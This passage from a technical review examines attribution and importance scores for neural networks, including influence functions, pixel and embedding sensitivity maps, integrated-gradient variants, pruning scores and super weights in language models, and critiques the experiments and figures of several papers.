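| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian score is the best Kreer and colleagues found in a wide search over settings. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models and expect better samplers to close it. For now, the method replaces one hard approximation with another. EK-FAC's small lead over the gradient product also fits the finding that curvature added little in fine-tuned language models.

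The Bayesian version saves time when there are few queries. For the largest Pythia models in the comparison, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which has to fit its matrices first. With many queries, EK-FAC can spread that initial computation over all of them. The Bayesian version still needs gradients for the noisy training steps, so it can't be used on models that provide only their outputs.

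### Tests that control what the model could have learned

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-influence examples contain what a model needed to learn. This required knowing which examples the model had learned from, so they trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the full data, and the other on a version without a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model got the construction or fact right, the removed sentences must have mattered. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

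They also subtracted the influence on an incorrect sentence from the influence on a correct one. For "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", for example, subtracting removes the influence related to what the sentences share, such as the topic of boys getting hurt, and should leave the influence related to the choice of pronoun.

The high-influence examples were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the construction or fact in question. How many did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the task, model size and method. This result is more favourable than Li and colleagues', and it comes from models trained from scratch instead of fine-tuned ones. It supports using influence functions to find examples to study more closely, but a high score alone doesn't show that an example taught the model a particular fact.

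Earlier studies of facts had similar results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another study, a keyword search found texts stating a fact more reliably than TrackStar did. But a text can influence an answer without stating it, so retrieving facts is an imperfect test of influence.

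Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared the rankings from 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or activations, agreed moderately well. Agreement between methods that use different kinds was low and varied with the task, but was consistent across models. Representation similarity may therefore be better at finding related training examples, as in Li and colleagues' tests, without more accurately estimating the effect of removing them.

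## Scoring pixels and embedding dimensions

An input map gives a sensitivity score to each pixel of an image or each coordinate of a text's embeddings. Researchers test these maps by changing the highest-scoring pixels or coordinates and counting how often the model's answer becomes wrong.

### How to make an input map

To make a map, one chooses an objective, runs the network forward and backward, and combines the gradients for each unit into one number. The unit may be a colour value, a pixel, a window of pixels, one embedding coordinate or a token's whole embedding. Networks usually resize an image and rescale its colours before the first layer, so a pixel on the map may not match a pixel in the original file.

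If the objective uses the predicted label and the prediction is wrong, the map marks the pixels that most affect the wrong answer, so changing them may correct the mistake.

Shu and Zhu mapped FI with windows of four sizes on the two test images for which DenseNet121 had the highest FI, a dog labelled as a bird and a handwritten 1 labelled as a 7. The vulnerable areas were mainly in or around the object, and they grew with window size. The odds bound explains some of this growth. With ten classes, nine independent directions are enough for FI to reach the bound, and a 3 × 3 window already has 9 values in a greyscale image and 27 in a colour one. In exact arithmetic, nearly every window of that size or larger should have the same FI, so the maps with larger windows are poor evidence of where the network is fragile.

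Shu and Zhu also took two images that ResNet50 classified correctly and slightly changed the pixel with the highest FI in each, which changed the predictions. They describe the original predictions as having a high probability, but they chose images with a large whole-image FI, which the odds bound allows only when the network's confidence is relatively low. Changing a different pixel might therefore have had the same effect.

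### Masking ten pixels

Dai and colleagues tested FI on MMBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images for vision-language models. They scored every pixel, masked the ten with the highest scores, and measured the model's accuracy again. They repeated the test with ten pixels chosen by the Jacobian norm, by a saliency map, and at random. The table gives the accuracy on one task, action recognition, and the mean over all four tasks.

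| Masked pixels | Qwen-VL, action | Qwen-VL, mean | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, action | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.931 |
| Random | 0.812 | 0.732 | 0.891 | 0.928 |
| Saliency map | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| FI | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.768 | 0.759 |

Random masking had almost no effect, and masking by FI did the most damage. But FI's lead over the Jacobian norm, averaged over the four tasks, shrank from 24 percentage points on Qwen-VL to 2 points on both the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

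Oddly, masking the pixels with the highest Jacobian norms raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on two tasks, from 0.549 to 0.587 on attribute recognition and from 0.882 to 0.906 on celebrity recognition. On the newer models, masking by the same score lowered accuracy nearly as much as masking by FI. The 24-point lead on Qwen-VL may therefore reflect a problem with the Jacobian norm on that model more than a strength of FI.

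Some of the figures for the newer models are doubtful too. The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models have identical original accuracies, to three decimal places, on all four tasks. They also have identical accuracies on function reasoning after masking by FI, by the Jacobian norm and by the saliency map. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to agree this closely, so some figures are probably in the wrong rows.

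The results have no error bars. If a task had 200 questions, an accuracy of 0.77 would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Comparing two scores on the same questions reduces the noise, but a gap of 1 percentage point, like the one on action recognition, could still be due to chance.

In their 2025 preprint, Dai and colleagues report the same Qwen-VL results to two decimals, along with a fifth task, attribute comparison, which the 2026 version omits. On that task, masking by Jacobian norm lowered accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43, while masking by FI lowered it to 0.46. The preprint also describes the masked units as ten patches, not ten pixels. If a patch is 14 × 14 pixels, a common size, ten patches cover 1,960 pixels.

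These experiments use the saliency map from an adversarial attack, not the original map. The preprint cites a 2018 variant of that attack by Rey Wiyatno and Anqi Xu, but the 2026 version of the paper cites Simonyan and colleagues. A pixel's Jacobian norm is between 1 and √3 times its score on the original map, so the norm is the better substitute for that map.

The experiment's ten random pixels are a weak control because many of them fall on the background. Ten random pixels on the object would show how much of the damage comes from location alone. The comparison also lacks a score designed for masking. To first order, masking a pixel changes the objective by the gradient times the difference between the mask colour and the pixel's current colour. None of the scores includes that difference, so a pixel that already has the mask colour can rank first even though masking it does nothing.

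### A map that exceeds the odds bound

The preprint includes a pixel map for one question from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The image shows an ocean food web, and the question asks which living thing is a decomposer. Qwen-VL assigned a probability of 0.72 to the correct answer, bat star, and 0.28 to kelp. After Dai and colleagues masked the ten highest-scoring patches, kelp became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.57.

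On the map, FI is between 0 and 1 in the background and reaches 4.9 around the relevant objects. But the answer has a probability of 0.72, so no pixel should score higher than the odds against it, which are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. A score of 4.9 is impossible at any level of confidence, because the most probable of four answers has a probability of at least 0.25, so its FI can't exceed 3.

Nearly every pixel in the map should also score 0.39, the ceiling, because a pixel's three colour values are normally enough to reach it when there are four answer classes. Choosing the top ten would then be the same as choosing ten at random. But on MMBench the top ten did far more damage than random pixels, so the computed scores evidently contained information that the definition removes.

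There are several possible explanations:

- The code may use each letter's probability within the whole vocabulary, without rescaling the four to add up to 1. The ceiling is then 1/P instead of (1 − P)/P, and scores can differ between pixels. A score of 4.9 would require P to be at most 0.20, so the reported 0.72 would have to be a rescaled figure.
- The map may show sums over patches. Thirteen pixels with an FI of 0.39 add up to about 5.1.
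- The calculation may be numerically unstable. Bat star and kelp account for all the probability to two decimals, so the remaining answers contribute only very small singular values, which the formula squares and inverts.
- The code may follow the formula as printed, with its misplaced transpose and undefined matrix.

The published results don't favour any one of these. Listing the four probabilities and the singular values next to each pixel's score would help find the cause. Until then, the masking results are evidence about the numbers Dai and colleagues computed, but not necessarily about FI as they define it.

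### Does the prompt change which pixels matter?

Dai and colleagues used the same food-web question to study how prompt wording affects the scores. They asked the model either to consider every detail in the image (the "aggressive" prompt) or to focus on entities and relationships instead of noise or possible masks (the "safe" prompt). The aggressive prompt raised the mean and maximum FI across pixels, and the safe prompt lowered the scores. They conclude that the aggressive prompt made the model more sensitive to changes in the image and the safe prompt made it less sensitive.

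A change in confidence could produce the same pattern. If a prompt lowers the probability of the predicted answer from 0.8 to 0.6, the upper bound on every pixel's FI rises from 0.25 to 0.67, even if the image affects the logits in the same way. Reporting the answer's probability under each prompt would show whether confidence explains the shift.

With the safe prompt, masking only the two highest-scoring pixels changed the answer to kelp, with a probability of 0.64. This single case is no evidence that the safe prompt made the model harder to mislead. A proper test would mask the same pixels under both prompts on many images and compare how often the answer changes.

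### Changing embedding coordinates

For text, Dai and colleagues used four subject areas from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They moved the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of embedding coordinates in the direction that makes the predicted answer less likely. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Coordinates changed | Pythia-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.290 | 0.767 | 0.823 |
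| Random | 0.288 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| SNIP | 0.262 | 0.669 | 0.746 |
| Saliency map | 0.251 | 0.627 | 0.745 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.245 | 0.623 | 0.746 |
| FI | 0.240 | 0.608 | 0.737 |

The SNIP score here is presumably the embedding value times its gradient. The printed formula instead multiplies the gradient by the perturbation, which is zero at the unperturbed input.

Accuracy again fell most with FI, but most of the drop comes from using a gradient-based score, not from FI specifically. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 8.6 points with FI and 7.7 with the Jacobian norm. The results for Pythia-1B are hard to interpret because its original accuracy is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

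In theory, FI shouldn't lead here. For a small step of fixed length, moving the coordinates with the largest absolute gradients gives the largest first-order rise in the objective, and those are the coordinates the Jacobian norm selects. FI doesn't depend on how strong a coordinate's effect is, so it can select coordinates with much smaller gradients. It could lead because the steps were too large for the first-order estimate to be accurate, because raising the objective isn't the same as changing the answer, or by chance.

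In the preprint, Dai and colleagues scored only the first token of each prompt. Pythia-1B has 2,048 coordinates per token, so 0.1 percent is about two coordinates. Pythia-70M has only 512, so 0.1 percent would be about half a coordinate, and the stated percentage can't be exact for that model. Results for the first token may not hold for the words that determine the answer.

On the business questions, the saliency map reduced Pythia-70M's accuracy to 0.002, compared with 0.110 for FI. By Dai and colleagues' own criterion, a better score lowers accuracy more, so the saliency map did better than FI. They nevertheless cite the result as a sign that the saliency map is unstable. An accuracy so far below 0.25 may mean that the model had stopped giving valid answers.

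### Integrated gradients

A confident model has small gradients, so a map based on the original image alone can miss pixels whose removal would change the answer. Path-based methods instead add up gradients along a path from an uninformative input, called the baseline, to the actual input. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients, the standard method of this kind, in 2017. For a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x, the attribution of coordinate i is

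IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the output to explain, such as a class's logit or log-probability. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over perhaps 200 or 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

Suppose an input value of 20 affects only the logit of the chosen answer, with a sensitivity of 1, and the answer has a probability of 0.9999. The gradient of log P is 0.0001 at 20, 0.69 at 10 and almost 1 at 0. Multiplying the input value by the gradient at 20 gives a score of 0.002. The average gradient from 0 to 20 is 0.54, and multiplying that by 20 gives 10.8, the exact change in log P. Using the logit as F would also avoid the underestimate in this case, but a network can saturate before its last layer, and a logit does not account for the rival answers.

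Integrated gradients would be a natural addition to the masking experiment if the baseline has the mask colour, although they explain the effect of replacing the whole image, not just ten pixels. Their main weakness is that the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however much it matters. The straight path also passes through faded images unlike those in the training data. The output often changes over a short part of the path and then levels off, so gradients from the rest of the path add mostly noise.

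### Following a path through the predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, replace the baseline image with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the shortest path, by Fisher–Rao distance, from the model's prediction to the uniform distribution, and mark waypoints along it. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the halfway point is (0.470, 0.325, 0.205).
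2. Change the image so that its prediction moves towards the next waypoint. The direction comes from the natural gradient, which uses the Fisher matrix for the pixels, with extra terms that keep the changes smooth across the image.
3. Limit how far both the prediction and the pixels can move in each step.
4. Multiply the gradient of the class's logit by the change in each pixel, add up the products along the path, and reverse the sign, because the path leads away from the original image.

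The path doesn't always reach the uniform distribution. On ResNet-50, the average KL divergence from uniform at the end of the path was 2.4, even without the limit on pixel changes, compared with 6.9 for a completely certain prediction over 1,000 classes. When the path stops short, the attributions explain the difference between the original image and the image where the path stopped.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method, FRInGe, with ten others on six ImageNet classifiers. One test restores the pixels of a blurred image in order of attribution and tracks the model's confidence. A stricter version also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. On the stricter version, FRInGe had the highest mean score on five of the six networks. On Inception-v3 it scored 0.761, against 0.673 for integrated gradients. On the simpler test, Blur Integrated Gradients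 came first on all six. Its path gradually blurs the image, so a test based on blurring may favour it.

Fisher–Rao geometry may not be the source of FRInGe's gains. Without the smoothing terms, the Fisher-matrix version scored slightly lower than an ordinary-gradient version on the stricter test for all six networks, though the differences were small compared with the error bars. On ResNet-18, the two versions scored 0.399 and 0.414, while the full method with smoothing scored 0.597. Martino and Tschiatschek tried ordinary gradients with smoothing on only one image. A full comparison with that version would show whether the geometry adds anything.

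A simpler version of the method merges all the classes except the one being explained. In the simpler test, it did better than the full method on five of the six networks, so tracking how probability moves among the other classes doesn't seem to help rank pixels.

The results on robustness are mixed. Martino and Tschiatschek made small changes to 64 images per network and measured the largest relative change in each map. The median was lower for FRInGe than for integrated gradients on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but higher on the other four networks. On Inception-v3, it was 0.108 for FRInGe and 0.038 for integrated gradients. FRInGe was also 5 to 22 times slower. On ResNet-152, one map took more than five minutes on a modern GPU.

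### Making maps more stable

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address the problem that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter its map while the prediction stays the same. At each step along the path, they divide the change in the output among the pixel values using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

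where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, so noise in the gradients has little effect, while a small τ concentrates them on the steepest gradients.

On ResNet101, the largest change in the attribution map under small random perturbations was 0.000086, about 8,000 times smaller than the 0.687 for integrated gradients. But this measure doesn't account for the overall size of the map, and spreading the output over all the pixels with positive weights makes each attribution tiny. On a measure that divides by the size of the map, the improvement was about 28 times.

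The method also has to identify the right pixels, since a map that gave every pixel the same value would be stable but useless. On tests of pixel order, Myana and colleagues found that it did about as well as the best alternatives, leading by an average of 0.44 percent across six networks. Its maps also matched the outlines of objects better. But because the weights are always positive, every pixel's share has the same sign at each step, so the map can't readily separate pixels that support an answer from pixels that count against it.

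## What happens when high-scoring parameters are set to zero

To test a score for weights, researchers usually set the highest-scoring weights to zero and see how much worse the model gets. They also call this masking, pruning or sparsification. Zeroing changes a weight by 100 percent, whereas the gradient, the Fisher information and FI describe the effects of vanishingly small changes. A score can therefore be exactly right about small changes and still poorly predict the result of this test.

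### From a small change to a deletion

In the three-parameter example, shrinking a by 10 percent raises the loss by 0.0203, and the first-order estimate is 0.0200. Setting a to zero raises the loss by 0.231, and the first-order estimate is 0.200, so the error grows from 1.5 percent to 13 percent. Adding half the squared weight times the Fisher information to the estimate removes nearly all of this error. That product is the second-order term here because the example's logits are linear in the parameters.

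| Deleted parameter | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Actual rise in loss | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.031 |
| b | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.031 |
| c | 0 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Deleting a and deleting c move the output distribution about equally far, but deleting a raises the loss more than eight times as much as deleting c does. Someone who measured only the loss would therefore conclude that c is unimportant and miss its effect on the output distribution.

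The Fisher diagonal ranks c first, although deleting c raises the loss least. Deleting a or b raises the loss by the same amount, but the gradient ranks b far below a. Weight times gradient and FI both rank the parameters correctly.

Adding the second-order term doesn't always make the prediction accurate. When a model gives its answer a probability of 99.99 percent, the two terms together predict that setting the earlier weight of 20 to zero will raise the loss by 0.022, but the loss rises by 10.8.

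### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Pruning researchers adopted second-order scores early. Le Cun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage to replace the assumption that a weight's size shows its importance, and tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their score, ½hθ², gives 0.024 for parameter c, close to the true figure, but only 0.030 for parameter a, because it omits the first-order term.

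Optimal Brain Damage also treats the Hessian H as diagonal, so it ignores interactions between weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept the whole matrix and let the remaining weights adjust to each deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, works as follows:

1. Near a minimum, a change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ.
2. Deleting weight q fixes one entry of δ at −θ_q and leaves the others free.
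3. Choosing the other entries to minimise the rise gives a cost of θ_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), which is the weight's score.
4. The best adjustment is −θ_q / [H⁻¹]_qq times column q of H⁻¹.

Hassibi and Stork compared Optimal Brain Surgeon, Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by weight size on a small network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time. On three benchmark problems, it needed 90, 76 and 62 percent fewer weights than training with weight decay. For NETtalk, a task of pronouncing written English, it produced a network with 1,560 weights that generalised better than an earlier network with 18,000.

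A low Optimal Brain Surgeon score means that deleting a weight raises the loss only slightly if the other weights are adjusted to compensate. Zeroing the weight without that adjustment may do much more damage. In the example, deleting a and raising b from 50 to 100 leaves every output, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but zeroing a and leaving b at 50 raises the loss by 0.231. The language-model experiments described below set weights to zero without adjusting the rest, so Optimal Brain Surgeon scores would tend to underestimate the damage.

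### Why the damage from a set is not the sum of the scores

For a set of weights zeroed together, the second-order estimate is

change in f ≈ −Σᵢ θᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼθᵢθⱼ

With n weights, the double sum has n diagonal terms and n(n − 1) cross terms. Adding up separate scores leaves out all the cross terms. The table shows how much this can matter for two weights when deleting either one alone would change the logit of class 1 by 0.5.

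| How the two weights are related | Sum of the two separate changes in loss | Change from deleting both |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise the logit, like a and b | 0.461 | 0.523 |
| The network multiplies them together to raise the logit | 0.461 | 0.231 |
| One raises the logit and the other lowers it | 0.059 | 0 |

In the second row, deleting one weight removes the whole contribution, so deleting the other has no further effect. In the third row, the absolute value of weight times gradient is 0.2 for both weights, and both might rank near the top, but deleting them together changes nothing.

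Conversely, scores can understate the importance of components that back each other up. If either of two components is enough for some ability, deleting one has no effect and both can score close to zero, but deleting both destroys the ability. Large deletions also push the network's activations outside their usual range, where gradients measured on the intact model no longer apply. Recomputing the scores after each small batch of deletions would reduce this error but would require many more backward passes.

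### Zeroing the weights with the highest FI

Dai and colleagues computed FI for every entry in every layer's weight matrices and zeroed a growing share of the highest-scoring ones. On four MMLU subjects, zeroing the top 2 to 3 percent of the weights of Qwen2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, reduced performance by up to 75 percent. Removing a random 5 percent often made almost no difference. In their geography example, zeroing the top 1 percent brought accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

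One percent of this model is about 70 million weights, so the result doesn't isolate a handful of fragile parameters. Qwen2-7B has 28 layers, each with roughly 3 percent of the weights, so the top 3 percent by FI could nearly fill one layer. Dai and colleagues do not report which layers the selected weights came from. If they are concentrated in one layer, part of the damage may come from disabling that layer, and a random selection spread over the whole model is a weak comparison.

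The 2025 preprint by Dai and colleagues specifies, unlike the 2026 version, that the random comparison used only weights with lower FI. This control is gentler than truly random removal, which would occasionally remove a critical weight.

The test on generated text used prompts from AlpacaEval, which measures how well models follow instructions. The table gives the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, adjusted for response length. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result of removing weights by FI and the second is the result of removing them at random.

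| Model | Intact | 6% removed | 8% removed | 10% removed | 12% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.09 / 0.42 | 0.01 / 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.10 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
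| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.02 |

Removing weights by FI does more damage in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama 3 8B at 6 percent and Qwen2 1.5B at 8 percent, where the differences are small. Most of the Llama models still work fairly well without the 6 percent of their weights with the highest FI, so the collapse of Qwen2-7B at 1 to 3 percent does not happen in every model and task.

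Random removal gives odd results for Llama 2 13B. The win rate falls to 0.34 at 8 percent, returns to 0.42 at 10 percent, and drops to 0.08 at 12 percent. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with the intact model's response, follows the same pattern, at 0.43, 0.68 and 0.19. The reported spread at 10 percent is only 0.01, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the rise, and a misplaced entry is more plausible. The anomaly matters because Dai and colleagues single out the 10 percent level in this experiment, and this row has the table's largest gap between FI and random removal.

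ROUGE-1 is also a doubtful measure of damage. Setting the 6 percent of Llama 3 8B's parameters with the highest FI to zero lowered ROUGE-1 from 1.0 to 0.46 but barely changed the win rate, so the model presumably gave different answers of similar quality.

A further experiment tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, on four kinds of image questions. Mean accuracy was 0.83 after removing the 5 percent of weights with the highest FI scores and 0.85 after removing 5 percent at random. At 10 percent, the accuracies were 0.63 and 0.78, and at 15 percent they were 0.31 and 0.66. Breaking this model took several times as many deletions as breaking Qwen2-7B.

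For weights, Dai and colleagues compared FI only with random removal. They tested SNIP, the Jacobian norm and the saliency map only on inputs. Their experiments therefore support the claim that high-FI weights matter more than random ones, but don't show that dividing by the Fisher information helps. Removing weights ranked by absolute gradient, weight times gradient or weight size might have done at least as much damage. There is some reason to expect this, because FI ignores how strongly a weight affects the output.

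### Masking by weight times gradient

Datta and colleagues used much stronger baselines and removed far fewer weights. They tested LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on school mathematics (GSM8K), commonsense questions (HellaSwag) and two sets of programming problems. After fine-tuning the models for these tasks, they scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices and ranked the weights across the whole model. They masked the weights with the lowest values, the highest values and the largest absolute values of three quantities: the weight, its gradient, and the weight times its gradient.

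For LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights chosen by weight times gradient brought performance close to zero on most of the tasks. Masking the same number chosen by gradient or weight alone reduced performance much less. With 8,000 weights chosen by weight times gradient masked, Qwen3-4B got one GSM8K question wrong, either repeating the name "Greg" or dividing money among three siblings instead of four. All six versions masked by gradient or weight alone solved the problem.

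The headline percentages are right. LLaMA3.2-3B has about 3.2 billion parameters, so 1,500 is 0.000047 percent, which Datta and colleagues round to 0.00005 percent. The 8,000 weights in Qwen3-4B are 0.0002 percent, also as stated. However, they report that they masked at most 6,665 of the 224 million weights in a single layer of Gemma3-12B and give this as 0.0003 percent, when it is 0.003 percent.

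Most of the selected weights were in the last layers. For Gemma3-12B, 2 parts per million is about 24,000 weights, few enough that 28 percent of them could come from one of the 48 layers. The average absolute score, however, is highest in the early and middle layers. A few extreme scores in the last layers therefore determine which weights get masked, and a layer can have a high average without containing any of them.

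Masking the parameters with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. The first-order theory does not explain this result. The score estimates how much the loss rises when a parameter is deleted, so masking these parameters should have lowered the loss.

Second-order effects are a likely reason that setting a weight to zero can do damage when its first-order score predicts an improvement. On a single example, the square of weight times gradient equals the squared weight times the empirical Fisher. A large score of either sign may therefore mark a weight whose deletion changes the output a lot, even if shrinking the weight slightly would lower the loss. Comparing the predicted and actual change in loss while gradually shrinking the weights would test this explanation and show when the predicted improvement turns into damage.

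Datta and colleagues compute the gradients on the evaluation set of the task they want to disrupt, so the masks may be specific to that task. Applying a mask chosen on mathematics problems to the programming problems would show whether the weights matter more generally. They don't include a random baseline, but this is a small omission because masking the largest weights or gradients is a harder comparison to beat.

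### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that deleting a single weight in an early layer of Llama-7B breaks the model, although Datta and colleagues describe the collapse from so few weights as a novel failure mode. Yu, Wang and colleagues call such weights super weights. The table gives the mean accuracy on seven tests and the perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

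| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Removing the super weight raised the average loss per token from 1.7 to 7.1. Some of the 7,000 weights in the comparison were larger than the super weight, so size alone can't explain the effect.

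The super weight is in a down-projection, the matrix that carries the output of a feed-forward block back into the residual stream. Each output of this matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. The super weight multiplies an unusually large input, and their product dominates the sum. This creates a huge activation, which reaches all later layers through the skip connections that carry each layer's input past it unchanged. Deleting the weight shrinks that activation by 75 percent and makes the model more likely to predict common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

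The large activation explains only part of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring it recovers about 42 percent of the loss. But two of the seven restored scores, for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's scores to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five benchmarks, restoring the activation recovers 31 percent of the loss.

To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and look for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projections, without computing gradients. After finding a super weight, they delete it and search again, which accounts for some of the interactions that a single ranking misses. They found no more than six in any model. Their list includes one in layer 24 of the 32 layers in OLMo-7B, although they state that super weights are always in an early layer. Instruction tuning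 did not change the locations.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that accuracy improved slightly at some values above 1. The model is therefore insensitive to modest changes in these weights but collapses when they are set to zero. First-order scores are least reliable in this situation, and weight times gradient could well give a super weight a low rank. The different locations also suggest that Datta and colleagues found mostly other weights. Yu and colleagues published the coordinates of the super weights, so one backward pass per model would be enough to rank them under each gradient-based score.

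Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights at published coordinates in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 60.6 to 27.0 percent. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Subramanian et al. attribute the smaller drop in accuracy to the larger model's capacity. Another possible reason is that they deleted only two weights, while the published list for this model has four.

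Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in five other models and saw no effect. They conclude that pruning super weights does not damage every language model. But they did not search these models for activation spikes, so the experiment shows only that size is a poor way to find super weights.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Only two of OLMo-1B's weights are on the published list, so a consistent spike doesn't by itself show that deleting the weight would be catastrophic.

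They then trained only the 4,096 largest "super weights" of OLMo-1B, and accuracy fell to 26.3 percent. Training the same number of random positions in the down-projections raised it to 64.2 percent, although this control used a single random seed. Nearly all of the 4,096 selected positions are merely large weights, so the result is weak evidence about the two weights that matter most.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its mean accuracy from 70.2 to 55.0 percent and its GSM8K accuracy from 89.6 to 42.4 percent. Neither of their two random controls lowered the mean by more than 0.01 points. These experts produce the same kind of huge activations,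 and removing them disrupts attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. An expert contains millions of weights, so this experiment can't show whether a single weight is responsible.

### Why the results are hard to compare

| Experiment | How weights were chosen | Number removed | Main comparison | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | FI | 1 to 15 percent of the model | Random weights | Not reported |
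| Datta and colleagues | Weight × gradient | 1,500 to about 24,000 | Extreme weights and gradients | Mostly last layers |
| Yu and colleagues | Activation spikes | 1 in Llama-7B | 7,000 largest other weights | Mostly early layers |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Published coordinates | 1 to 6 | Largest weights, in other models | Mostly early layers |
| Su and colleagues | Activation spikes | 1 to 10 experts | Random experts | Early layers |

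The experiments set anywhere from one weight to almost two billion to zero. Even when many weights are set to zero, a few of them could cause all the damage. If the top 1 percent by FI includes a model's super weights, setting the other 70 million to zero may not matter. Repeating the FI experiment with the super weights left in place would settle this.

Super weights can distort the random baseline as well. Llama 3 8B has three known super weights, so deleting a random 10 percent of all its weights removes at least one of them 27 percent of the time. An average over a few random runs then depends heavily on how many of those runs happen to delete a super weight. Drawing the random weights only from those with low FI may avoid deleting super weights, which would make random removal look safer than it is.

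The damage can look small or severe depending on the task used to measure it. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 percent. OLMo-7B shows the opposite pattern, as its perplexity rose drastically while its accuracy fell moderately. Multiple-choice accuracy can survive severe damage because the model only has to rank a few fixed answers, while a long calculation can fail at any step.

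A fair comparison would compute every score on the same model and prompts, then zero the selected weights and test the model on different prompts. The scores should include FI, the absolute gradient, weight times gradient, and the squared weight times the Fisher information, with weight size and activation spikes as baselines that need no gradients. Zeroing 1, 10, 100 weights and so on, up to a few percent of the model, would cover the range of the existing experiments.

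For each mask, the control should contain the same number of random weights from each matrix, so that both are spread across layers in the same way. A second control could also match the sizes of the weights, since setting a large weight to zero is a larger change. Both controls need many random draws, with the known super weights either always included or always left out.

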